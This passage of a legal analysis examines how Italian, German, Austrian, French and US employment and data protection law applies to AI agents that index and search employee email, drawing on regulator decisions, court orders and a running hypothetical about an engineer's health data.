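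The region had not signed a union agreement because it considered computers and mailboxes to be work tools, which are exempt from that requirement. The Garante agreed that staff need email to do their jobs but said the exemption covers only software that strictly serves the worker's task. It generally does not cover a system that runs without the worker noticing, or one that lets the employer process the data further for its own purposes, especially if the worker can't switch that function off. The metadata fell outside the exemption because the system collected them regardless of what the worker wanted, only the employer and its supplier could use them, and they remained even after the worker deleted the message.

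Lombardy pointed out that the unions had never asked for negotiations. The Garante replied that the employer must seek an agreement. It also rejected the argument that the region could not have known the rule before the guidance appeared, because the Garante's decisions had taken the same position since 2016.

Lombardy signed union agreements during the investigation, one for managers and one for other staff, and continued to keep the metadata for 90 days. The Garante found a breach of Article 4 only for the period before the agreements. With union consent, Lombardy could therefore keep metadata for more than four times the indicative period.

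Browsing logs can reveal a good deal about private life, and the Garante found that systematically collecting them also breached Article 8, even with consent. The region had divided the data among three suppliers. One held the computer's network address, another linked that address to a device number, and the third linked the device number to a name. The Garante welcomed this arrangement but noted that the region could still identify an employee by asking all three.

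It also found that Lombardy should have carried out a DPIA for both sets of logs, since employees are vulnerable and the logs allowed systematic monitoring. The fines came to €50,000: €20,000 for the metadata, €25,000 for the browsing logs and €5,000 for help-desk records dating back to 2016.

### Does short retention harm security?

Lombardy defended keeping browsing logs for 12 months on security grounds. Some attackers stay in a network undetected for months or even years. They may never trigger an alarm, because each step is small, such as a connection at an unusual hour, and the pattern emerges only when someone analyses logs covering a long period. An employer that deletes its logs after a few weeks could lose the evidence of how an intruder got in.

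The Garante's 2024 guidance allows logs to be kept for security reasons, for a period suited to detecting and containing incidents. In Lombardy's case, it objected to the combination of collecting everyone's browsing data in advance, storing it for a year and being able to trace it to individuals. It ordered the region to cut the storage period to 90 days and anonymize any logs it kept longer. The region also had to encrypt the names of the employees assigned to each computer, and investigate anomalies at department level before looking at any one person's machine.

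This answers much of the objection, because anonymous logs can still show unusual connections over a year. But they can't show which computer an intruder infected six months ago, and the decision gives employers no method for finding it. The region had weakened its case by reporting that no alert in the previous 12 months had required it to identify a machine.

Rossi (2026) calls data retention the main point of friction between privacy and security, and argues that neither the Garante nor the EU's Court of Justice has reasoned about it consistently. The Garante changed its retention period from seven days to 21 without publishing how it derived either figure, which gives that criticism some support. But security is a weak reason to retain an agent's index, because tracing an intruder mostly requires records of connections and logins, and seldom a searchable record of what staff wrote to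 each other.

### Mailbox backups

A backup contains whole messages, so it resembles an AI agent's index more than a log does. Selectra, a company in Bolzano with 151 employees, used the program MailStore to copy mailboxes automatically, and kept the copies for three years after a person left. In February 2021 it stopped working with a sales agent whom it suspected of taking trade secrets. A forensic firm copied the backup of his mailbox, and Selectra used emails from it (34, by his count) in a lawsuit in Venice.

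Selectra told the Garante that the backups protected its systems against attacks and failures. The Garante rejected this in its *Provvedimento del 17 luglio 2024* (2024) because the company had not explained why security required keeping them for three years, and because it had used the software to examine the man's mail and sue him. The Garante added that an employer may process data to defend its rights in a dispute that already exists or is about to begin, but may not store everyone's mail in case a dispute arises.

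Selectra also argued that Article 4 did not apply because the man was self-employed, but the company backed up its employees' mailboxes too, and could use the copies to reconstruct their work in detail long afterwards. It had told workers in writing that its tools could monitor them remotely, but had not sought the agreement that Article 4 requires for such tools. Its privacy notice did not mention the backups. The Garante fined Selectra €80,000 and banned further use of the data extracted with MailStore. However, under Italian law, the rules of court procedure determine whether a judge may use such emails as evidence.

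Two decisions from 2026 go further. In one, ITAS Mutua, an insurer in Trento, had kept mailbox backups offline for five years and said it had never used them to check on anyone. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 12 marzo 2026* (2026), storage is processing even when it is offline, and the backup was a potential means of monitoring whether or not anyone used it that way. The Garante fined the company €50,000 and advised it to file the documents it needed in a document management system instead of relying on old mailboxes.

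The scooter maker Piaggio was more careful when it investigated internal reports of misconduct by two employees. It consulted its data protection officer in November 2022, documented a balancing test, and had a contractor extract emails from the two employees' mailboxes using chosen keywords and dates. It obtained at least 18 emails from one mailbox and 94 from the other, and dismissed both employees in March 2023.

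Garante Privacy fined Piaggio €460,000 in its *Provvedimento del 18 giugno 2026* (2026). Piaggio had relied on Italian case law that permits "defensive checks" when an employer has a well-founded suspicion of wrongdoing. Italy's highest court limits these checks to data acquired after the suspicion arose, but Piaggio had searched about two years back. It could do so only because it kept backups of all staff email throughout their employment and for five years afterwards. The Garante held that only the account holder should have access to archived mail, unless the holder asks for help, and prohibited Piaggio from accessing the content of the company email it had stored.

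The limit on defensive checks can keep employers from searching old messages, which often contain the best evidence of past fraud. Without the limit, an employer could archive everything and wait for a suspicion to justify a search. Garante Privacy noted that courts have not applied the doctrine uniformly and that it has no power to rule on the doctrine.

An AI agent told to search all employees' email for misconduct uses only data that predates any suspicion, so the case law on defensive checks would not cover it.

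### Is an agent a work tool?

None of these decisions concerned an AI agent, but the tests in the Lombardy case are easy to apply to one. An assistant that answers questions about its user's own mailbox looks like a work tool, because the worker decides when to use it, sees what it produces and needs the answer for a task.

The indexing and logging behind the assistant are harder to exempt as work tools. Indexing runs even if the worker never asks a question. With Copilot, administrators can search the log of prompts and answers, and the worker cannot prevent it. One product can therefore fall under both paragraphs of Article 4, just as the Garante treated the mailbox as a work tool but not the long-term log of its traffic.

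Company-wide search that managers can use falls much more clearly under the first paragraph. A firm might introduce it for finding documents, and a manager could then ask it which team members have been complaining about their workload.

Article 4 applies to tools that make monitoring *possible*, and ITAS breached it without checking on anyone. The manager could have typed that question on the first day, so the tool already made monitoring possible before the prompt. The firm should have sought an agreement before it gave managers access, and a sensible agreement would say what managers may ask. A question outside its terms might still be unlawful, and paragraph 3 would probably then stop the firm from using the answer against a worker.

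If an administrator lets a personal AI assistant search other people's mailboxes, or gives managers access to its logs, the tool itself has changed. The firm should then reassess it, even if it looks the same to users.

An employer could fairly object that nearly all software leaves records, so the exemption for work tools would cover almost nothing if the mere possibility of monitoring disqualified a tool. The Garante in effect concedes this with the 21-day period. A firm might claim similar treatment for an index that serves only the mailbox owner and covers only recent mail. It would struggle to do so for a permanent index of everyone's messages, because it would have to explain why staff need one to do their work.

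### Indexes, summaries and stored notes

Suppose the engineer in the firm of 400 mentions the medical treatment in a message on 1 March. The server log of that message is deleted on 22 March, and the engineer deletes the message itself in April, but in December the agent still has its note that the engineer is unreliable.

Read literally, the guidance applies the 21-day period only to server logs, so it doesn't cover the note, the index or a summary of the message. A firm could comply with the guidance and still have an agent that keeps a record of who wrote to whom and what about. Even a rule that covered all metadata would not cover the note, which contains no address or time.

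The Garante's reasoning applies to more records than its retention limit does. The guidance excludes message content because the worker controls it in the mailbox. The engineer has no such control over the note. It resembles the metadata in the Lombardy case, which the system created without the worker's involvement, held for the employer's use and kept after the worker had deleted the message. An index entry is harder to classify. If the software removes it as soon as the worker deletes the message, the worker keeps some control, but a copy that remains after deletion is much like one of Selectra's backups.

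An Italian employer should assume that Article 4 and the GDPR's storage limits cover what an agent derives from mail, even though no decision sets a specific number of days for keeping it. The employer would have to base the retention period on the purpose of the data. For example, once a manager has read a note explaining why a project was late, there is little reason to keep it in the agent's memory, which Spain's regulator treats as a separate subject. The firm could keep a version of the note from which nobody could identify the engineer.

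The engineer could also demand to see the note. In the ITAS case, a former employee asked for a copy of his mailbox, and the company first sorted out what it considered strictly personal and blacked out parts of the rest. Garante Privacy held that all correspondence in an individual account is the account holder's personal data, and ordered the company to give him full access. The agent's note is not in the mailbox, but it is about the engineer, so the same right of access should cover it unless the firm can show a specific harm to someone else's rights.

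### Incidental findings about health

Article 8 prohibits *inquiries*. The firm's obvious defence, which is true in ordinary language, is that the manager asked why a project was late and nobody inquired about anyone's health.

The Lombardy decision weakens the defence. Nobody had asked which websites employees visited out of private interest, and the region said it had never used the logs to check an employee's behaviour. Garante Privacy still found a breach of Article 8, because the system collected this information about everyone and the region could trace it to individuals. The content of email usually reveals more than a list of websites. On this reasoning, a company-wide index could breach Article 8 before it produces any finding about health.

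The comparison has limits. Every mail server stores private messages, and the Garante has not suggested that running one breaches Article 8. Lombardy's breach depended on both systematic collection and long retention. If an agent searched only the project's channel, came across the treatment and left it out of the answer, the firm could reasonably argue that it had made no inquiry.

In the example, however, the agent used a fact about the engineer's health to judge the engineer's reliability. The dates of an absence may well be relevant to professional aptitude, since absence can affect performance, but the medical reason generally isn't. The firm could have learned the dates from its attendance records.

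The Garante prefers employers to avoid collecting irrelevant private information rather than promise not to use it. This is difficult for an agent, which has to process a message to recognise it as private. A narrower search partly avoids this problem. The firm could also adopt the stepwise checks that the Garante imposed on Lombardy. The agent would first report which stage of the project is late, and would look at an individual's messages only if that didn't explain the delay.

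## Works councils in Germany, Austria and France

If an Italian employer can't agree with its unions on a monitoring tool, it can ask the labour inspectorate for permission. A German employer has to deal with its works council, which its employees elect. On certain subjects the council has a right of co-determination, so the employer may not act until the council agrees or a conciliation committee issues a decision that replaces the council's agreement.

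French employers must inform the *comité social et économique* (CSE), the French counterpart of a works council, and wait for its opinion, but they don't have to follow it. Even so, French judges have repeatedly suspended AI tools because employers introduced them before the committee gave its opinion.

### German co-determination over tools that could monitor

Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils co-determination over technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Since the 1970s, the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, has read this more broadly than its literal wording, to cover any device objectively suited to monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 it applied the rule even to an Excel spreadsheet for recording attendance.

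An agent that can search every mailbox in the firm of 400 meets this test because any manager could ask it how quickly the engineer answers email, even if the firm only wants to find documents faster.

Works councils also have a say over many personal assistants, because the software can be used to monitor employees. The law firm CMS discusses Microsoft's Copilot in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*. When Copilot writes the minutes of a video meeting, it records who said what, so people who weren't there can trace each participant's behaviour. The employer and the council then have to settle which kinds of monitoring the software makes possible and which of them the employer may use. Many companies and councils have agreed to tell participants before a meeting is recorded and let them object, and CMS suggests doing the same for Copilot.

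According to the law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), an employer must reach an agreement with the works council before it puts AI that can monitor employees into productive use. A council elected after the system was introduced can still claim its rights. A bypassed council can ask a labour court to stop the rollout or suspend a system already in operation. A court may also decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

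Co-determination also covers general principles for assessing staff, and guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. Covington thinks a general assistant such as Copilot would not normally trigger the rule on selection guidelines. But if the firm of 400 used the agent's assessments of engineers' reliability to decide which of them to move, it would probably need the council's agreement to those criteria as well.

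These rules apply to private companies. Public bodies have separate staff representation laws. Some observers were surprised that the federal law has no AI provisions and want parliament to add them (Zöllner 2024, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*).

### The Hamburg ruling on private ChatGPT accounts

On 16 January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court ruled on a works council's attempt to stop an employer from allowing ChatGPT at work. Schulke and Papke, in *Germany*, call it the first decision on the question. The employer had published guidelines for AI on its intranet. According to Loschelder (2024), AI use was voluntary, and employees who chose to use ChatGPT had to open private accounts and use it through a web browser.

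The council lost on every ground. Employment Law Worldview reports that the council had relied on three parts of section 87(1): no. 1 on workplace conduct, no. 6 on monitoring and no. 7 on health and safety. The monitoring argument failed mainly because the employer could not see who used ChatGPT, when, or for what. SKW Schwarz's *Co-determination rights of the works council when using ChatGPT?* (2024) discusses the browser, which recorded visits to ChatGPT as it would visits to any other website. OpenAI may well have kept its own records, but the employer could not use them to put pressure on its staff. Bird & Bird stresses that use was voluntary and took place entirely in the browser.

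An agent in a company's email system differs on almost all of these points. The employer provides the account, decides which mailboxes the agent may search, and often holds searchable logs of prompts and answers, information the Hamburg employer did not have.

Voluntary use also protects fewer people than it did in Hamburg, where an employee could avoid any risk by not opening an account. The engineer in the firm of 400 may never have used the agent, but it still searches the engineer's messages whenever a manager asks about the project.

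The ruling still helps an employer that merely tolerates employees' use of private chatbots. Applying the ruling to an employee who connects a private agent to a company mailbox would be risky, because the employer's mail system might then log what the agent opens.

### What a works agreement cannot permit

A works council's agreement doesn't by itself make the processing lawful. Article 88 of the GDPR allows collective agreements, as well as national law, to set more specific rules for employment. German employers have often relied on works agreements as a legal basis, but the EU's Court of Justice has set limits on this in two German cases.

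The first, C-34/21, concerned teachers in the state of Hesse whose lessons were livestreamed during the pandemic. The education ministry did not ask for the teachers' consent, because a Hessian law allowed employers to process employee data where necessary for the employment relationship. In March 2023 the Court of Justice held that a "more specific" rule must add something particular to employment and include suitable safeguards for workers' dignity, interests and rights. A rule that only repeats the GDPR's general conditions does not qualify, and national courts must disregard it unless it meets the GDPR's separate requirements for a legal basis in national law.

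In December 2024 the Court of Justice held in C-65/23 that a works agreement must comply with the whole of the GDPR, including its rules on necessity, lawful basis and sensitive data. The employer and the works council have some discretion in drafting the agreement, but a court must be able to review fully whether the processing is necessary. The employer in the case had transferred employee data to its parent company while testing the cloud-based personnel software Workday. A works agreement allowed it to transfer certain items, such as names and work email addresses, but the employer also sent salaries, home addresses and tax numbers.

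In May 2025, the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 for the loss of control over the data. An agent that searches 400 people's mail could lead to 400 such claims, worth €80,000 in total at the same rate.

An agreement with the works council therefore could not make it lawful for the 400-person firm to keep a permanent index of all staff email. The engineer could still argue that the firm did not need to index everyone's messages to find out why one project was late. A council may have good reasons to compromise, such as winning job guarantees, but the GDPR does not let it trade away an individual employee's rights.

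After C-65/23, it makes more sense for works councils to examine an IT system's entire compliance with data protection law, since an agreement that breaches the GDPR gives the employer little legal protection. Some employers think councils already pay too much attention to data protection. CMS complains that councils often want this wider examination, although their right concerns the monitoring of behaviour and performance.

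### The Austrian decision on a missing agreement

Austria's data protection authority has ruled on the opposite case, in which an employer lacked a required works agreement. According to CMS's *If a required works agreement is missing* (8 September 2026), the decision (DSB 2025-0.960.016) is final, but no court has reviewed its reasoning.

The employer used a program called MyHR to collect feedback about supervisors and pass it to managers. The employer had a framework works agreement on employee data, but it did not cover MyHR. After an employee complained, the authority found that the employer had breached data protection law and banned it from using the program until it had a valid works agreement.

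The authority treated section 96 of the Austrian Labour Constitution Act, which requires the works council's consent for certain measures, as a more specific data protection rule under Article 88 of the GDPR. On that reading, processing without a required agreement is itself a breach of the GDPR, and the employer could not rely on its legitimate interests instead.

Italy reaches a similar result by statute, through its Privacy Code. The Austrian reasoning is easier to attack because C-34/21 requires a more specific rule to contain suitable safeguards. A court might doubt that a rule meets this requirement if it demands the works council's consent but leaves the safeguards to the agreement. CMS hopes that the Court of Justice will settle the question.

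For now, the decision gives Austrian employees a way to complain to the authority free of charge, even if the works council doesn't want a dispute.

### Five French orders

Article L. 2312-8 of the French Labour Code requires an employer with at least 50 employees to consult its social and economic committee before introducing new technologies or making important changes to health and safety or working conditions. Article L. 2312-38 separately requires consultation before an employer decides to use methods that allow it to monitor employees' activity. According to Mondaq, consultation delays a project by one month, or two if the committee brings in an expert.

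Judges issued the five orders below in urgent proceedings, where they can quickly stop a "manifestly unlawful disturbance". The orders are provisional and do not bind other courts.

| Court and date | What the employer introduced | Main reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, 14 February 2025 (MetLife) | Several AI applications in a "pilot phase" | Staff were already using them, so rollout had begun | Suspension; €1,000 a day for breaches; €5,000 in provisional damages |
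| Créteil, 15 July 2025 (press group) | Tools for transcribing, summarising and writing articles | AI is a new technology likely to affect journalists' work | Suspension |
| Paris, 2 September 2025 (France Télévisions) | An upgraded HR chatbot and a new generative AI platform | Only the platform introduced new technology | Consultation and suspension for the platform, each with a penalty of €1,500 a day |
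| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 (CS Group) | Two skills programs replacing an older one | Wider use, including in appraisals | Consultation and suspension, each with a penalty of €500 a day |
| Paris, 10 February 2026 (Copilot 365) | A four-month trial with volunteers | Not an important project | The judge annulled the committee's vote to appoint an expert |

### When a trial becomes a rollout

The MetLife and Copilot cases both depended largely on whether the employer was still testing. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA* gives the dates in the MetLife case, and the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company* (2025) names the employer, a French branch of the insurer. MetLife told its committee about the applications in January 2024 but refused several requests for a consultation. The committee sued in June. MetLife opened a consultation on 26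 September, but the committee returned to court in November because staff were using the tools before it had given its opinion.

MetLife argued that it was only experimenting. The judge found that all the employees concerned were using the new tools, at least in part, and concluded that the pilot was the first stage of implementation. Lexplicite adds that MetLife considered the consultation over because the two-month limit had passed, so the committee's opinion counted as negative. The judge rejected this too, because the consultation was still running when the committee applied to the court.

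In the same article, the lawyer Maïté Ollivier distinguishes a trial that helps an employer choose a tool from a pilot that begins to install it. A Paris judge had drawn this distinction in January 2024, in a case about a platform where employees entered the time they spent on each task so that their employer could compare it with a standard time. The company called the platform an experiment, but it had to consult first because it had already decided to introduce a new system of this kind.

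In the Copilot case the distinction favoured the employer. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* explains that the trial was to last four months and involved only volunteers, and that the employer had not yet decided on a wider rollout. The judge also found very little effect on working conditions, because the assistant was not meant for particular tasks or jobs and did not change how the company organised work. The judge considered the committee's fears about lost jobs and more intense work hypothetical, and added that higher productivity does not in itself endanger health. CMS does not mention an appeal.

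A committee can also call in an expert too early. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such disputes, ruled on one such vote in *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026). The online media company Konbini planned to dismiss nine employees, eight of them journalists, and the committee wanted an expert to study the effects on those who remained. The court upheld the annulment of the vote because Konbini had not yet planned how to reorganise the newsroom, so the project was still undefined. The case did not involve AI, but an employer could make the same argument about an agent whose uses it has not yet worked out.

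### What counts as new

Most of the other disputes were about whether the technology was new and what it would change for employees. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, the Créteil judge was the first to expressly treat deploying AI as introducing a new technology. The press group had repeatedly refused to negotiate a framework for using AI. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended but let the company's AI working groups continue. The committee had also asked for a daily penalty.

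Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) describes a Paris Court of Appeal ruling of 21 May 2026 that took an equally broad view. A specialist media company had set rules for using tools such as ChatGPT and put an editorial assistant on its intranet. The facts closely match those of the Créteil case, so this was probably the appeal in that case. The court held that a technology counts as new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere and some employees have already used AI on their own initiative. It ordered the company to suspend the tools until it had consulted the committee.

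France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, had similarly argued that its employees were already connecting to outside AI services from work computers, and that its MedIAGen platform merely made this safer. MedIAGen was one of two tools at issue in the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé* (2025). It was a platform for using commercial AI models securely, and staff could also build their own assistants on it for everyday tasks. It had about 800 users, and the company wanted to offer it to everyone.

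The judge ordered a consultation. She accepted that the platform's effects were not precisely known, but the company's own documents mentioned greater efficiency and automating tasks. The platform's use by 800 people for about a year did not help the company, because it had never consulted the committee about it. But the judge refused provisional damages because the company's view of the law had been open to serious argument.

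The other tool, Raiponse, was a chatbot that answered employees' questions on topics such as their rights at work. The committee had given its opinion on the first version in 2022. In March 2025 the company replaced the chatbot's older language-processing software with a large language model. The judge decided that the new version merely added topics and documents. The new version might give wrong answers, but the old one had also been wrong about 15% of the time.

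This part of the order is hard to reconcile with the rest. The judge treated generative AI as obviously new in MedIAGen but not in Raiponse, although the upgrade had added summaries, drafting and translation to the chatbot. The Raiponse ruling is better explained by the committee's failure to show, or even allege precisely, that the new functions would affect employees. If so, the order does not give employers a general right to change models without consultation.

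The CS Group case supports the same conclusion. The software company had used the program WHOZ in two business units to record skills and produce CVs. When the licence expired, it planned to replace WHOZ with Napta and Cornerstone Skills. According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé* (2026), WHOZ already used AI, and the judge found that the new functions did not go substantially beyond the old ones. She still ordered a consultation, because all employees would now use the programs and managers would use the data in annual appraisals. Management had called adoption "inevitable", so it could not easily argue that use was optional.

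CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* concludes that the effects on employees now count for more than whether the technology is new. That seems right and suits agents well, because the firm of 400 could use the same model and index to find a contract or to judge an engineer.

### Why the Copilot employer won

The short trial with volunteers explains much of the difference, but the committee's choice of legal ground also mattered. It argued that Copilot was an important change to health and safety or working conditions. The France Télévisions judge had held that the ground of new technology requires only a possible effect on employees, not an important change. CMS believes that the Copilot committee would have lost on that ground too, because it had not identified a concrete effect. But the MedIAGen committee won even though that tool's effects were also uncertain.

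The law professor Grégoire Loiseau criticises the France Télévisions order in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. He accepts that a committee need not prove actual harm, but he thinks it should point to a foreseeable risk before the employer has to consult. Some employees had used MedIAGen for months, so the committee had had time to find evidence. The objection is fair for a tool whose effects users can see, but weaker for an agent that searches other people's mail, since those people may not know that it has mentioned them in an answer.

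None of the five orders was based on an employer's ability to monitor staff. The CS Group committee cited Article L. 2312-38, but the judge relied on Article L. 2312-8. A committee whose employer introduces an agent that reads email would probably do better to start with Article L. 2312-38, which covers methods that make monitoring *possible*, much like the German test. The committee could point to the agent's searchable logs, or to managers' ability to ask it about a named employee, without having to prove that the agent makes work harder.

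ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reports that on 30 September the union CFE-CGC issued a formal warning to the Paris transport operator RATP, alleging that it had failed to consult employee representatives about AI.

### Agents that change after approval

A consultation covers the system as the employer describes it, but an agent can change a great deal afterwards. Suppose the firm of 400 properly consults its employee representatives about an assistant that searches only its user's own mailbox. Over the next year, the vendor installs a stronger language model, an administrator lets the assistant search project mailboxes and connects it to the attendance database, and someone switches on its memory. The assistant can now write the note calling the engineer unreliable, but the firm never consulted the representatives about a tool that could do this.

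When a project develops in stages, French law requires the committee to give its opinion before each decision. The France Télévisions judge cited a 1996 ruling of the Cour de cassation to that effect. The rule works well when managers make a few large decisions, such as moving from a trial to a full rollout, but it is harder to apply to a dozen settings changes that each look trivial. The employer may also make no decision at all when a vendor updates the model or the agent revises its own stored instructions.

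Loiseau proposes that an employer should consult again only after a substantial modification. He takes the idea from the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which requires consultation when a platform introduces automated monitoring or decision-making systems or substantially changes their use. The directive doesn't cover ordinary offices, but its standard is sensible because it depends on how an employer uses a system as well as on the software.

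The CS Group order strongly suggests that expanding from two business units to the whole company triggers the duty again. Extending an agent from its user's mailbox to other people's mail is a bigger change, because it affects people who have never used the agent.

If managers start using the agent's answers in appraisals, the CS Group order suggests that the employer would need to consult the works council again, even if the software stays the same. In Germany, the council would also have a say in the assessment criteria.

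The significance of a new tool or permission should depend on what it lets the agent find out about employees or do to them. Permission to book meeting rooms would hardly matter, but access to attendance records would, because the agent could combine an absence with a message about medical treatment. The German test is whether the new connection makes further monitoring possible, and access to attendance records clearly does.

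Turning on an AI agent's memory for information about employees should require a new agreement or consultation, even though it may only involve changing one setting, because stored notes can shape the agent's later answers to other managers.

The Raiponse ruling gives employers their best argument that a replacement model needs no consultation. But a model that could already find messages about a late delivery may, after an update, also reliably identify employees who seem unhappy. The employer would then have a new way to monitor staff without having changed any permissions. A German council would have a strong case, but it would first need to find out what the new model can do, which the employer may not know.

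Managers can't practically send every new question to the employee representatives before asking the agent. As in Italy, the original agreement has to specify what managers may ask, and someone has to check the logs for questions it doesn't allow.

French employers have a lighter duty for some of these changes. Article L. 2312-38 requires them to *inform* the committee before introducing automated personnel management and whenever they modify it. An agent that helps allocate staff could fall under this rule, in which case the employer should tell the committee about an update even if the committee has no right to give an opinion on it.

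The Austrian decision could make a missed consultation much more serious. The employer in that case had a framework agreement, but it did not cover the program in question. By the same reasoning, an employer might breach the GDPR from the day an administrator switches on an agent function that its agreement does not cover. The employer could then be liable without having bought or installed anything new.

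### The employers' objection

Employers argue that they could not run modern software if every change needed a consultation. They are partly right. If an agent gained one relevant function a month and each consultation took two months with an expert, consulting on a year's changes one at a time would take two years. The committee might then give its opinion on a version that the vendor had already withdrawn.

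Going back to an old version can also be impossible. France Télévisions told the court that it could not suspend the new Raiponse because the publisher had stopped maintaining the previous version. The judge did not have to decide whether this was a valid defence. Loiseau adds that suspending a tool always has drawbacks, which courts should weigh against the benefit of a late consultation. A company that delays a security update while it waits for the works council's opinion could expose the messages that the consultation is meant to protect.

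This objection is convincing for routine updates, but much less so for permissions, because the employer decides when to let an agent search more mailboxes. Employers also do not always limit the objection to small changes. Despax (2026) reports in *Consultation du CSE sur l'IA* that some managements refuse to consult even on the first introduction of AI, describing it as just another tool, an experiment or a technical development.

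Germany's governing coalition has taken up the employers' concerns. Covington reports that the coalition wants to make it easier and faster for companies to introduce AI while respecting co-determination, and expects employers' associations and unions to develop proposals. A faster conciliation procedure would reduce delays. Exempting updates altogether would be harder to justify, given how much an update can change.

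CMS proposes a temporary agreement under which the works council tolerates an AI system for a fixed period. During that period, a group of experts observes how people use the system, and the council may have a right to audit it. The two sides then negotiate a permanent agreement. This suits an agent better than a single approval based on the vendor's description. But the firm would already depend on the agent when those negotiations began, so the council would find it harder to refuse.

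An agreement could also approve limits on the agent instead of a particular version of it. For the firm of 400, it might let the agent search project channels but not private mailboxes, bar it from storing notes about individuals, and allow only certain managers to ask it questions. The firm could then install a new model without the council's approval, as long as tests showed that the agent stayed within those limits. It would tell the council about each new model but negotiate again only if it wanted to change a limit. Employers would avoid most of the delay, although the council would need technical help to judge the tests.

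The agreement should also cover what happens to the agent's data if a court suspends the agent. In the French cases, judges stopped employers from using or rolling out the tools. A similar order would keep managers at the 400-person firm from asking new questions, but it would not delete the note about the engineer, and the agent could use that note again once the suspension ended.

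## The United States: wiretap law, notice statutes and California's new rules

An American employer doesn't need a works council's agreement to connect an AI agent to staff email, and in most states it doesn't have to tell staff. Federal law rarely stops an employer from searching its own mail system. The more serious limits come from labour law, the laws of a few states, and protections for people outside the company whose messages end up in its mailboxes.

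### Why an employer may usually read company mail

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968 and extended it to email in 1986. The Act forbids intentional interception of a communication, which means acquiring its contents with a device. Federal appeal courts have held that interception must occur during transmission. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids unauthorised access to messages stored on a provider's system, but it exempts access that the provider authorises.

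*Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003) shows how much this allows employers to do. Richard Fraser sold insurance for Nationwide as an independent agent. The company learned that he had drafted a letter asking competitors whether they wanted to take over policyholders, and it feared that he was also passing on secrets. It searched its file server for his email and ended his contract.

The federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected his claims under both statutes. Nationwide had not intercepted the messages, because they had already arrived. It also ran the system that stored them, so it fell under the exception that lets a provider search stored messages. The judges read that exception literally and did not ask whether Nationwide had a good reason to search or could have searched less, which a European court would have asked first.

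On this reading, the firm of 400 breaks neither statute by indexing 800,000 stored messages, and that holds whether the manager asks about a late project or the engineer's health. Nationwide ran its own server, while most firms now rent their mail system from a company such as Microsoft. An employer would argue that it still provides the mail service to its staff, or that the vendor has authorised its access by contract, and one of these arguments would probably succeed.

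An agent that handles each message as it arrives comes closer to intercepting it. In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), a federal tax officer secretly set a rule in his supervisor's Outlook that forwarded her mail to him. An appeals court upheld his conviction under the Wiretap Act because the copying happened at almost the same moment as delivery. An agent that sorts incoming mail can copy it just as quickly.

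Two exceptions usually protect the employer even then. Federal law requires the consent of only one party to a communication, and an employee who accepts a monitoring policy has normally given it. The Act also exempts some equipment used in the ordinary course of business, and courts developed this exception mostly in telephone cases.

The consent and business exceptions both have limits. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a saleswoman had agreed to let her employer monitor her sales calls, and her supervisor listened while she told a friend about a job interview elsewhere. The appeals court held that her consent did not cover personal calls, and that the business exception let the supervisor listen only long enough to tell that the call was personal. By analogy, an employee who agreed years ago to "monitoring for security purposes" may not have agreed to an agent that assesses how reliable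 people are.

Employees can also sue for intrusion under state law, but they rarely win when the messages are on a company system. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), the company had repeatedly assured staff that their email was confidential and that it would not dismiss anyone over their messages. It then dismissed a manager over messages to his supervisor. A federal judge in Pennsylvania still found that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

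### Where the permission ends

The New Jersey Supreme Court set a well-known limit in *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010). Marina Stengart, a nursing manager, used a company laptop to write to her lawyer from her password-protected personal Yahoo account. After she resigned and sued for discrimination, the company had the laptop's hard drive copied, and its lawyers read messages the browser had automatically saved there.

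The judges held that Stengart could reasonably expect messages between her and her lawyer on a personal account to stay private. The company's policy did not mention personal accounts or warn that the laptop kept copies. The judges added that even a perfectly clear policy would not have let the company read the messages.

Stengart's choice of account mattered a great deal. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California employee had emailed her lawyer from her work address, although the company had warned staff that such mail was not private. The court compared this to consulting a lawyer loudly in the employer's conference room with the door open. An agent limited to company mailboxes will therefore read fewer protected messages than one that can also search laptops, where personal webmail leaves traces. An employer could reduce the risk of reading protected messages by excluding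 browser files and mail to or from law firms.

The provider exception also covers only the employer's own system. In a 2008 New York case, the owner of a fitness business, Pure Power Boot Camp, read a former employee's Hotmail using a password still saved on a company computer. The judge ruled that this violated the Stored Communications Act. An AI agent that operates a web browser could accidentally do the same if an employee has stayed logged in to a personal account.

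The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when they organise or discuss their pay and conditions together, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not spy on such activity or give the impression that they are doing so. A manager who asks the agent which engineers have been complaining about pay would probably break this rule, even though the firm owns the messages.

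It is less clear whether indexing alone would. In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board proposed treating surveillance as presumptively unlawful if, taken as a whole, it would tend to deter a reasonable employee from organising. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. An employer with a unionised workforce may also have to bargain before introducing new surveillance, as the Board held in a 1997 case about hidden cameras. This duty to bargain is the nearest American equivalent of co-determination, but most private-sector workers have no union.

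The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to make disability-related inquiries of employees unless the inquiries are job-related and necessary for the business. The firm of 400 could argue, as in Italy, that the manager only asked about a project. This defence would be stronger here because the Act does not forbid collecting irrelevant private information in advance.

### What a notice of "monitoring" tells staff

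Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. Their statutes are short and date from before employers had agents.

| State | Required notice | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut (1998) | Prior written notice of the types of monitoring that may occur, which the employer can give by posting it | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for each later offence |
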